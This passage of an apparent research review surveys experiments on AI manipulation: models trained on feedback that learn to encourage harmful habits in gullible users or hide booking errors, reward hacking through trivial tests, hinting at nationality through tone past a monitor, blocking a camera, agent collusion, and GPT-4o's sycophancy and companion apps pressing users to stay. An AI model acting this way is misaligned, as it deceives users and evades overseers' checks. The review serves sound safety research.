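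Some of the remaining gap may come from timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, while a covert mention could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the covert chatbot's effect was 0.099. Velez and colleagues caution against reading this as causal, because people's behaviour during the study determined who was in that group. Their main comparison doesn't show how much of the 21-point shift would have lasted a month.

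A smaller experiment on the same platform suggests that covertness isn't the main obstacle. During the third week, before the main treatment began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction to present social media favourably to half of them and to give the rest a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, five times as much as the eight weeks of covert argument, and three weeks later the effect was still 0.101. The two experiments used different questions and topics, so the numbers are hard to compare exactly, but a hidden instruction clearly worked better when the conversation was certain to be about its subject.

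Participants in the covert group rated the platform as slightly more biased than the others did and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages during the study. They noticed something even though a second model had checked each mention of basic income and deleted the closing paragraph if the mention there seemed forced. This filter was meant to make the persuasion harder to notice. A safety filter that catches only clumsy manipulation could accidentally make the remaining manipulation harder to notice too.

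### Width, repetition and openness

These experiments don't support the rule that wider channels carry more influence. A face that smiles or frowns moved people's choices from an even split to 70%, while eight weeks with a fluent chatbot moved support for a policy by about a point. Choosing a square and holding an opinion about welfare are too different for the percentages to be compared directly. It is more useful to compare how much other information people had. Participants learned about the squares only through the faces, whereas voters bring their own experience and values to a question about basic income and hear about the economy from many other sources.

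The formula from the prosecutor example supports the same conclusion. With a 50% threshold, a sender can succeed 60% of the time with someone who starts at 30%, but only 10% of the time with someone who starts at 5%. Two messages are enough in both cases, so limiting the number of messages protects the second person no better than the first. Good independent evidence can help either of them.

A system can use repeated interactions to build up trust and exploit it later, or to repeat an argument. The square task and the investment game rewarded building trust, because every move affected what people did next. Velez and colleagues mostly tested repeated argument, using a few brief mentions over two months, and found little effect. Their result is reassuring about scattered hints, but much less so about a long series of answers that all bear on one decision. Settling an oracle's reward after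 each answer, as the low-bandwidth design requires, removes the reward for building up trust, but it doesn't prevent a single open conversation from being persuasive.

Participants clearly recognised that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them, but knowing this didn't protect them much either. By most of the definitions in the first section, its influence wasn't manipulation, since the chatbot hid nothing and may have given them good reasons. That distinction may matter less than the outcome to an operator deciding whether to lift a restriction, because a case for wider permissions can look sound and still be harmful if the operator can't tell what it leaves out.

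Commercial incentives may still push chatbots towards hints. Velez and colleagues took opening messages from 437 conversations and had the chatbot answer them again under the open-persuasion instruction. A reward model, a program that predicts which answer users would prefer, scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the openly persuasive ones. A developer who trained a chatbot only on user preferences would therefore tend to discourage heavy-handed argument more than passing mentions. This is less worrying if passing mentions barely work, as was the case with basic income.

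### From voters to operators

None of these experiments tested people whose job is to check an AI system. Trained operators have advantages over online workers choosing squares. They know that a system produces the answers and may know what it optimises, so they wouldn't have the mistaken view of the sender that the square task relied on. They can check a claim against records or ask a colleague. They can also demand stronger evidence before taking a step that can't be undone, which is the one defence that clearly lowers the prosecutor's success rate.

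In other ways operators are more exposed to influence than voters. The covert chatbot had no opening for most of its eight weeks, but the assistant that writes weekly reports has one every week, because its reports are about what its manager has to decide. The social-media experiment is therefore probably a better guide here than the 1-point result. The manager may also know little about the project except what the assistant reports, making the manager more like the people choosing squares than a voter with a settled opinion.

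A system's influence over a particular person could also depend on having data about how that person responds. The trained adversary did well against people like those in its data and much worse against a different kind of learner. A system might lack such data on its operator at first, but a record of which reports the operator approved is the same kind of data as the 484 people's choices. Developers who train chatbots on feedback routinely collect such records.

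The expert results don't fill this gap, because Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with debaters and canvassers at persuading others. An experiment on operators would need people trained to resist persuasion, a decision with real consequences, and a system whose permitted messages the researchers vary from one word to free text. Velez and colleagues note that even a small average shift could matter in a close election, where many votes add up. But an approval gate with one gatekeeper fails if that person gives way, so the experiment would also need to report the spread between the most and least persuadable operators, which matters at least as much as the mean.

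## Experiments with trained systems: whether narrow actions stop manipulation from being learned

The program that steered people between two squares had that as its objective. Most developers reward something more ordinary, such as clicks, approval or sales, and hope their system will get it without manipulating people. Several research groups have tested whether this happens by training systems that could only pick items or write text. They used simulated people because letting a system practise manipulation on real ones is expensive and raises ethical problems.

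### A recommender with six options

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, gave a simulated recommender only six actions. Each was a different mix of content, from which a simulated user picked one item. The recommender was rewarded for engagement, measured by how well that item suited the user's current tastes. Users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy, and users with certain tastes were easier to engage because they chose more predictably. The recommender could therefore increase its reward by serving users' existing tastes better or by shifting users to tastes that were easier to serve.

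The table gives total engagement for four recommenders. The last two columns show how the same items score against users' initial tastes and against the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By original tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
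| myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender earned the most engagement, but with items that its users would originally have valued at roughly nothing. The myopic recommender was rewarded only for immediate engagement, not for preparing users for later recommendations. It still moved users in the same direction, though less far, as a side effect of serving them in the present. The penalised versions were also rewarded for items that suited users by the other two measures. For the long-horizon recommender, this reduced engagement by about 30% and removed most of the drift.

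Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting where a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and they took their rule for how users' tastes change from an economic model. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how much real recommenders shift people's preferences. But they show that limiting a system to a few options does not prevent manipulation when it can choose among them repeatedly.

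### Rewarding text with a thumbs-up

A language model has far more than six actions, even if it writes only one or two replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on short conversations with simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. Each round of training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the next round used new conversations.

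| Setting | Replies | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| therapy-style chat | 1 | support for a harmful habit the user wanted to indulge | to encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| help with a booking | 2 | no mention of an error in the booking tool | to claim success, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| advice on a risky action | 2 | the user going ahead and enjoying it | to leave out the drawbacks |
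| political questions | 1 | agreement with the user | to endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned it too.

In the therapy setting, most people probably wouldn't reward such replies. Williams and colleagues therefore made some users gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest more independent, and had each user's ratings reflect their character. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model still learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else proper advice. It didn't need to be told explicitly that a user was gullible, because other cues also worked.

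On standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as before training. The researchers gave another model, trained with 10% of users susceptible, a private space to reason in. There it usually justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes while openly planning to manipulate the user for their own good.

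The experiment had no real users, and Williams and colleagues call the ratings in the risky-action setting unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real users giving such feedback would be enough for a model to learn manipulation. They also note that a model usually has no information about the paid rater judging its answer, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters in general. Hiding the operator's identity and history from a system would give similar protection, though an assistant that reports to one manager every week would almost certainly pick up information about that manager.

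### Winning an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, rewarded models for beating a competitor. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two versions of each, and 20 simulated people with different life stories, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. Training then taught the model to write more like the version the majority preferred. A second method also taught it to predict what the audience had thought of each version. El and Zou prompted the models to stay truthful.

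These are the results of the second method. GPT-4o checked the messages for claims that the source material didn't support.

| Task | Model | Win rate against its untrained self | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
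| social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's summary reports these changes as relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation for Qwen on social media. That increase is also large in absolute terms, from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing for Llama is only about three extra pitches, which is smaller than the difference between repeated checks of the untrained model's pitches. The summary also pairs this 14% rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, although the two figures come from different training methods. Its election figures combine one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation.

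Llama made fewer false claims on social media after training, even though its posts became more popular. With a second simulated audience, which had demographic profiles instead of life stories, misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average. Systems evidently learn different behavior depending on what their audience rewards.

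Human participants compared product descriptions from the trained and untrained Llama and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to its win rate in the simulation. This confirms that the persuasive gain carried over to people, but it doesn't show that deception caused the gain. El and Zou note that real customers can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims, which the simulated audience had less opportunity to do.

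### Good answers with something attached

Training on human approval can also reinforce behaviour that nobody approves of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Each comparison records which answer was preferred but not why. If the better answers also tend to mention a particular brand, the reward model may learn to favour answers that mention it.

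Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a model to exploit this. When a prompt contained "can you", the model was meant to write a good answer that mentioned AI in half of cases and a poor answer that didn't in the other half. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by how helpful and harmless they were. In 41.2% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer mentioned AI and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse happened in 0.12%. A survey of human judges found much the same pattern, at 36.1% and 1.3%.

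After reinforcement learning, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 100%. Generating 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest predicted reward raised it from 20% to 60%, with no further training of the model. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one that didn't mention AI 79% of the time. In a version of the experiment where the biased and unbiased answers were equally good, the bias didn't grow.

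Repeated sampling also amplified nine other biases, including promotion of Tesla, claims that one sex is superior, and requests for information or resources. Such requests matter for restricted systems because, if a model's best answers happened to include requests for wider access, raters who cared only about the answers could reinforce the requests too. Filtering out poor answers would not help, since the requests would be in the good ones, but a fixed menu would help if it offered the answers without the requests.

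The experiment shows that existing RLHF methods are bad at removing a link between quality and bias that is already in the model. Hahm and colleagues found that techniques designed to make RLHF more robust couldn't fully solve the problem without making the answers worse. The researchers trained the link into the model themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that models would develop one on their own.

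### When developers block one route

According to the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument, a system will replace a forbidden tactic with a similar one. Williams and colleagues saw this in the booking setting when they used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The trained model stopped learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was harder for GPT-4o-mini to recognise as harmful, and probably harder for users too.

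The experiments tested several versions of the filter, including one with a written list of principles, one with a five-point scale of harm, and one that trained the model away from the rejected conversations. None was best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that the filter let through. Adding ordinary safety training data also worked poorly, even when it made up three quarters of the total. It improved the benchmark scores but did not fix the behaviour in the therapy setting.

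This comes close to testing a restriction on actions, but the filter only withheld conversations from training. The model could still tell the lie but was never rewarded for it.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a related claim about penalties in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Reward models often favour long answers, so developers sometimes penalise length. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a reward model's scores minus a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word). The answers became shorter but expressed more confidence, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right, although its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels.

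They call this reward bias substitution and define it by comparing the policies that result from training before and after a correction. For a feature such as confidence, let $\phi_j$ be how much of it an answer has. The correction changes its average by

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy trained on the old reward and $\pi'$ the policy trained on the corrected one. Substitution occurs when an irrelevant feature that the correction didn't target changes and the true quality of the answers fails to improve.

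Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on such a set can distinguish a successful correction from one that substitutes another bias or one that goes too far, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. The trained policy writes different answers, and the damage may appear only in those. Checking the policy's answers for several features at once does distinguish the three outcomes. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias instead of moving it. Similarly, an operator who bans threats and then checks only whether threats have disappeared can't tell whether the system has stopped manipulating people or switched to another method.

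The penalty changed the reward but left every action available, so it is only an analogy for a restriction. An infinite penalty is equivalent to a ban in one simple case, where training finds the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\alpha$. That policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\beta(a)e^{r(a)/\alpha}$ (see the section on learning agents). Suppose the base policy for the weekly report threatens 1% of the time, flatters 4% and tells the truth 95%, the rewards are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 respectively, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The trained assistant then threatens 56% of the time, flatters 30% and tells the truth 13%. Banning threats, or giving them an infinite penalty, leaves 70% flattery and 30% truth.

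The ban makes both remaining actions about 2.3 times as frequent. The assistant flatters more often but also tells the truth more often, so whether the ban was worthwhile depends on how much harm each action does. Banning one action shifts a system towards others that score well and that it already tends to take, and these may be honest.

A length penalty doesn't fit this simple case, because every answer has a length, so the penalty changes the relative scores of all the answers. Short answers also have less room for caveats, so some of the extra confidence may come from brevity. A reward model supplied the scores, and there was no operator whose beliefs the system could change. The booking experiment is therefore better evidence about manipulation, although the length experiment has the better control condition.

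### When a stated incentive changes behaviour

These experiments used reward to train the model, whereas Zaman and colleagues only described incentives in prompts. Their results varied widely from task to task. The table shows how strongly behaviour responded to the instructions, the stated incentive and the difficulty of the task. The numbers are average slopes across six models and are comparable only within a row.

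| Task | What the model submits | Instructions | Incentive | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bargaining | a claimed valuation, after discussion | 0.112 | 0.250 | 0.034 |
| shared fund | a contribution of 0 to 20 tokens, and messages | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.023 |
| debate | arguments for a false claim | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.056 |
| sales | answers to five factual questions | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.087 |
| committee | ratings of four candidates | 0.327 | 0.181 | 0.603 |

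In bargaining, the penalty for lying was subtracted directly from the model's score. Five of the models clearly responded to this penalty, but Llama, the only one that didn't reason before answering, hardly responded.

In this study, "difficulty" measures how useful manipulation is for success. At the highest difficulty in the sales task, the product is known to be defective and an honest answer loses the sale. This is a manipulation incentive by this report's definition, and the models responded to it much more than to the reward mentioned in the prompt. The result suggests that models respond to whether manipulation would help them succeed, even when an explicit promise of reward has little effect.

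Narrow outputs did not prevent manipulation here either. The models that buried messages in the email-sorting task could only forward, flag, archive or draft a reply to each one. How manipulative a model was on one task also barely predicted how manipulative it was on another. The average correlation between the models' rankings on different tasks was 0.055, and the most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in sales.

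### The same actions with a shorter horizon

Another approach leaves the actions alone and shortens the period over which reward counts. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, aim to prevent what they call multi-step reward hacking, where a system earns undeserved reward through several steps that would not work individually. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for all the reward that follows it. MONA gives an action credit only for

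$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval. The overseer judges how useful the action will be later, but without waiting to see what happens. In practice, the trainer cuts each recorded episode into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and then applies the usual training method.

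Suppose the assistant that writes weekly reports could spend one week persuading its manager to adopt a looser marking scheme, which would raise its scores in later weeks. Ordinary training would count those later scores as reward for the persuasion, but MONA would not. BoMAI, the system in the sealed room, also ignores later episodes to remove the same incentive. It still plans within an episode, whereas MONA's horizon can be as short as a single reply.

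Farquhar and colleagues prove that at each step a MONA agent has an instrumental control incentive on the immediate state, reward and approval, but not on any later state or reward. They then compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same actions and step-by-step rewards for both methods.

In the coding environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. It earned high reward, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better programs.

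The loan environment also had two steps. The model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow did so 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The ordinarily trained model scored higher, yet a monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost none. The model had learned to hint at nationality through tone, describing the same finances more warily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

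The monitor may not have taught the model to hide its reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still hinted at nationality through tone. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The third environment was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in two. Agents with long horizons learned to do this. The MONA agent pushed in a single box, as intended.

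None of these environments included a person, so they test tampering with an evaluation rather than manipulation of an operator. The two have the same structure when an action in one step sets up an undeserved reward in the next.

### What the overseer may look at

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer determines its approval. In another version of the loan experiment, the overseer's approval of a summary depended on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading it, which put the outcome back into the reward. The agent still had no reason to cooperate with its own next step, but it learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality in its decision.

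Approval is safest when the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, but they can then approve only plans they could carry out. Asking experts or a prediction market lets the overseer recognise cleverer plans, but this is riskier. In the loan case, traders might spot the hidden hints and correctly predict a high score without mentioning that it was undeserved.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) follows up the grid experiment. Using the original researchers' released data, Heath confirmed that agents given ordinary neural-network training blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and agents trained with MONA never did. Heath did not repeat the full training runs. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with classifiers trained on examples of good and bad behaviour. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only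 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. More training might have made it useful or taught it to block the camera.

### What MONA costs and what one step still allows

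MONA can't learn a good plan that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably have disapproved. However, MONA isn't necessarily limited to human performance. If the overseer's approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert. With ideal approval, it is optimal. Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they considered the risks too low to justify its likely drawbacks.

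MONA does not prevent undesired behaviour that earns reward within a single step. In the coding environment, a model could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. An assistant trained with MONA would still gain by flattering its manager in this week's report, or by making a bad plan sound promising. This is consistent with the incentive theorem, under which the agent keeps its incentive to influence the immediate approval.

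In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the model learned to manipulate in the therapy and political settings even though each conversation ended after one reply, so there was no later reward to prepare for.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that overseers can detect single-step hacks more easily than multi-step ones, and should choose steps small enough to evaluate. This is sensible for code, which others can test, but helps less with a persuasive paragraph, because the paragraph affects the overseer's judgement. Farquhar and colleagues also can't prove that multi-step hacks never occur, since a first step that looks good for other reasons might happen to set one up. They consider this much less dangerous than a system that searches for multi-step hacks.

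They consider limiting the action list a reasonable alternative to a short horizon when designers know which actions are risky and there are few ways to reach any outcome, but inadequate for general-purpose agents. The two methods could work together, since a short action list makes each step easier to evaluate and a short horizon stops the system from earning reward by combining individually harmless steps.

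### Incentives that training fails to find

Good behaviour does not prove that an incentive is absent. Farquhar and colleagues built an auction environment that they left out of their main results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher spending limit in half of them. Both could profit by letting the agent with the higher limit win for almost nothing. Ordinary training rewarded this, and the agents tried it. Some signalled their limits in messages, and others signalled through their opening bids, which were 0.0001 for a high limit and 0.01 for a low one. Their rewards jumped, but they eventually went back to competing, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the training set-up, which had to update several agents over long episodes.

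The lack of collusion in the final bids does not show that the agents had no incentive to collude under ordinary training. Williams and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they trained on longer conversations. They found no significant increase in harmful behaviour over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable, so the result is little evidence either way about whether longer horizons are safe. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive being present and a learner pursuing it. A better training method might lead the learner to pursue the incentive even if the reward and the permitted actions stay the same.

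Trained systems also sometimes learn behavior they have no incentive for. The model in *Alignment Tampering* came to mention AI in every answer, although its judges gave no credit for the word, and the myopic recommender shifted tastes although it got no reward from later shifts. Removing an incentive would not by itself have prevented either behavior.

Farquhar and colleagues separated the two explanations in the grid environment by starting MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent already knew the trick, so it couldn't be failing to discover it. Training still removed the behaviour, in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch. Researchers could test a restricted language model in the same way, by starting with one that already manipulates its operator through the permitted actions. If further training strengthens the manipulation, the restriction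 has left the incentive in place.

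## Observation of deployed systems that can only talk or recommend

Companies also train models on feedback from real users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The model needed no new powers to do this, since it influenced users through what it wrote to them.

### The GPT-4o update

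OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and the weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, gives the cause as too much focus on short-term feedback.

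An invented example shows how an extra reward signal can change which answer training favours. Suppose a model is already able to write both a frank answer and a flattering one. The primary signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the reward, the frank answer earns 0.74 and the flattering one 0.58. If ratings make up half, the frank answer earns 0.65 and the flattering one 0.70.

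OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The new version did well on standard test sets, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings as the new reward, so flattery that raised the score in training would raise the test result too.

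OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports, citing three employees, that staff had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight in user feedback. According to The Decoder, the restored version also had sycophancy problems. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept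 offering GPT-4o until February 2026, when it still scored higher for sycophancy than any other OpenAI model.

The episode is evidence that an incentive can act through text alone. OpenAI changed the training, and the model shifted towards answers that one of the new rewards favoured. Williams and colleagues had already found the same effect in experiments with simulated users. But OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. A firmer test would retrain the model without the thumbs signal and keep everything else the same.

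The episode doesn't show intent, because training on ratings can make a model flatter users even if it has no plan to win their approval. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions testing whether the model would switch tactics once flattery stopped working, a test like the one Carroll and colleagues suggest.

Restricting the model's possible actions would have helped little unless the restrictions were extreme. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, in ordinary sentences that a filter could not easily distinguish from sympathy or encouragement. Limiting it to a fixed menu of answers would have prevented this, but would also have made ChatGPT useless as a general assistant. OpenAI instead changed the model's instructions, went back to a model trained without the new signal, and set out to revise how it uses feedback.

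### Which harms users mark down

User ratings can still be a useful reward if people mark down answers that harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined whether users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, do this. A language model first classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality. In these conversations, Claude rarely invented facts and more often enthusiastically confirmed what the user already believed, for example that relatives or government agencies were spying on them.

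OpenAI warns that mental health emergencies among ChatGPT users are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the reported figure a lot. The warning applies equally to the 0.076%.

Sharma and colleagues then looked at over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting people's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice in ways that didn't reflect their own values, which many of them said they regretted. Ratings therefore seem to discourage harm that people notice, but not harm that leaves them satisfied. This is only a correlation, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have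 rated a different answer.

A developer doesn't have to pass this bias on to its models. Anthropic trains some models with a preference model, a reward model meant to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited harmful answers, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the ones the preference model scored highest. Selecting answers this way didn't substantially change the rate of harmful answers, so the preference model didn't discourage this kind of influence, though it didn't reward it as clearly as users' ratings did.

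### Replacing the user as judge

Anthropic's later *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a different judge, an automatic classifier, to look for sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It was about twice as common when users pushed back on what Claude said.

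Anthropic created artificial conversations about relationships that included the kinds of pressure that had led to sycophancy. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles, without considering the user's approval. Anthropic then gave the new models the beginnings of real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor on relationship guidance, and it also improved on other subjects.

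Here too, the company changed the reward and left the model free to write anything. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, since many other things changed between the two models. Another weakness, similar to the one in OpenAI's A/B test, is that Claude models graded both the training answers and the final results. A kind of flattery that Claude doesn't recognise could therefore survive the training and go undetected in the test.

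Companies also decide what to measure and publish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model handled emotional reliance better than its predecessor in tests for users under 18. Those tests use deliberately difficult cases, and OpenAI warns that the scores don't estimate how often such behaviour occurs in normal use. So they can't be compared with Anthropic's percentages. The public sees only models that passed their developer's checks, so observation misses manipulation that companies caught before release.

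### When users say goodbye

Outsiders can study a product without the company's help by using it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand.

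Five of the apps replied manipulatively to 37.4% of goodbyes, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, so the rate across all 1,200 goodbyes was 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleading with users to stay and hinting at something they would miss.

To measure the effect on real people, De Freitas and colleagues built their own chatbot. After chatting with it for 15 minutes, 1,161 participants said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, with the neutral one slightly changed, and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

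| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| plea not to leave | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

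Replies that hinted at something more to say kept people longest, and they didn't make people significantly more likely to want to quit. A company that monitored only customer annoyance would therefore drop the pleading and keep the hints. Greater enjoyment of the conversation didn't explain why participants stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving. The extra time was short, however, and the experiments don't show whether such replies bring people back the next day.

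It is unclear why the apps behaved this way. Most of them earn more when people stay longer, so a company might have written these tactics into its app's instructions, or training on engagement might have reinforced them. De Freitas and colleagues leave this open. There are also more innocent explanations. On Character.ai, users create the characters, and some may have written a clingy one on purpose. The simulated users had instructions to ask engaging questions and then left abruptly after four exchanges, so a human might also have asked why they were leaving so soon. Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid these replies, but its purpose and business model both differ from those of the other apps, so it doesn't settle the cause. Researchers would need the companies' prompts and training rewards to determine that.

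A narrower action space would help more here than it would have with GPT-4o. Goodbyes are fairly easy to detect, and De Freitas and colleagues found them in real conversations with a list of just 60 expressions. An app could answer every goodbye with a fixed, polite farewell, which would block a manipulative reply whether a company, a user or a training process had produced it. But if training rewards time spent in the app, the model could learn to use manipulative messages earlier in the conversation. The rule would also often not apply, since only 12% to 23% of the conversations in the three datasets they examined contained a goodbye.

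### A feed that can only choose posts

A social media feed only chooses which posts to show and in what order. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's feed, which ranked posts by how likely a user was to reply, share or otherwise engage with them. In February 2023, they collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They then asked the users whether they wanted to see posts like these.

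Users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the chronological feed, and they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's choices also contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and its political posts left users feeling worse about the other side.

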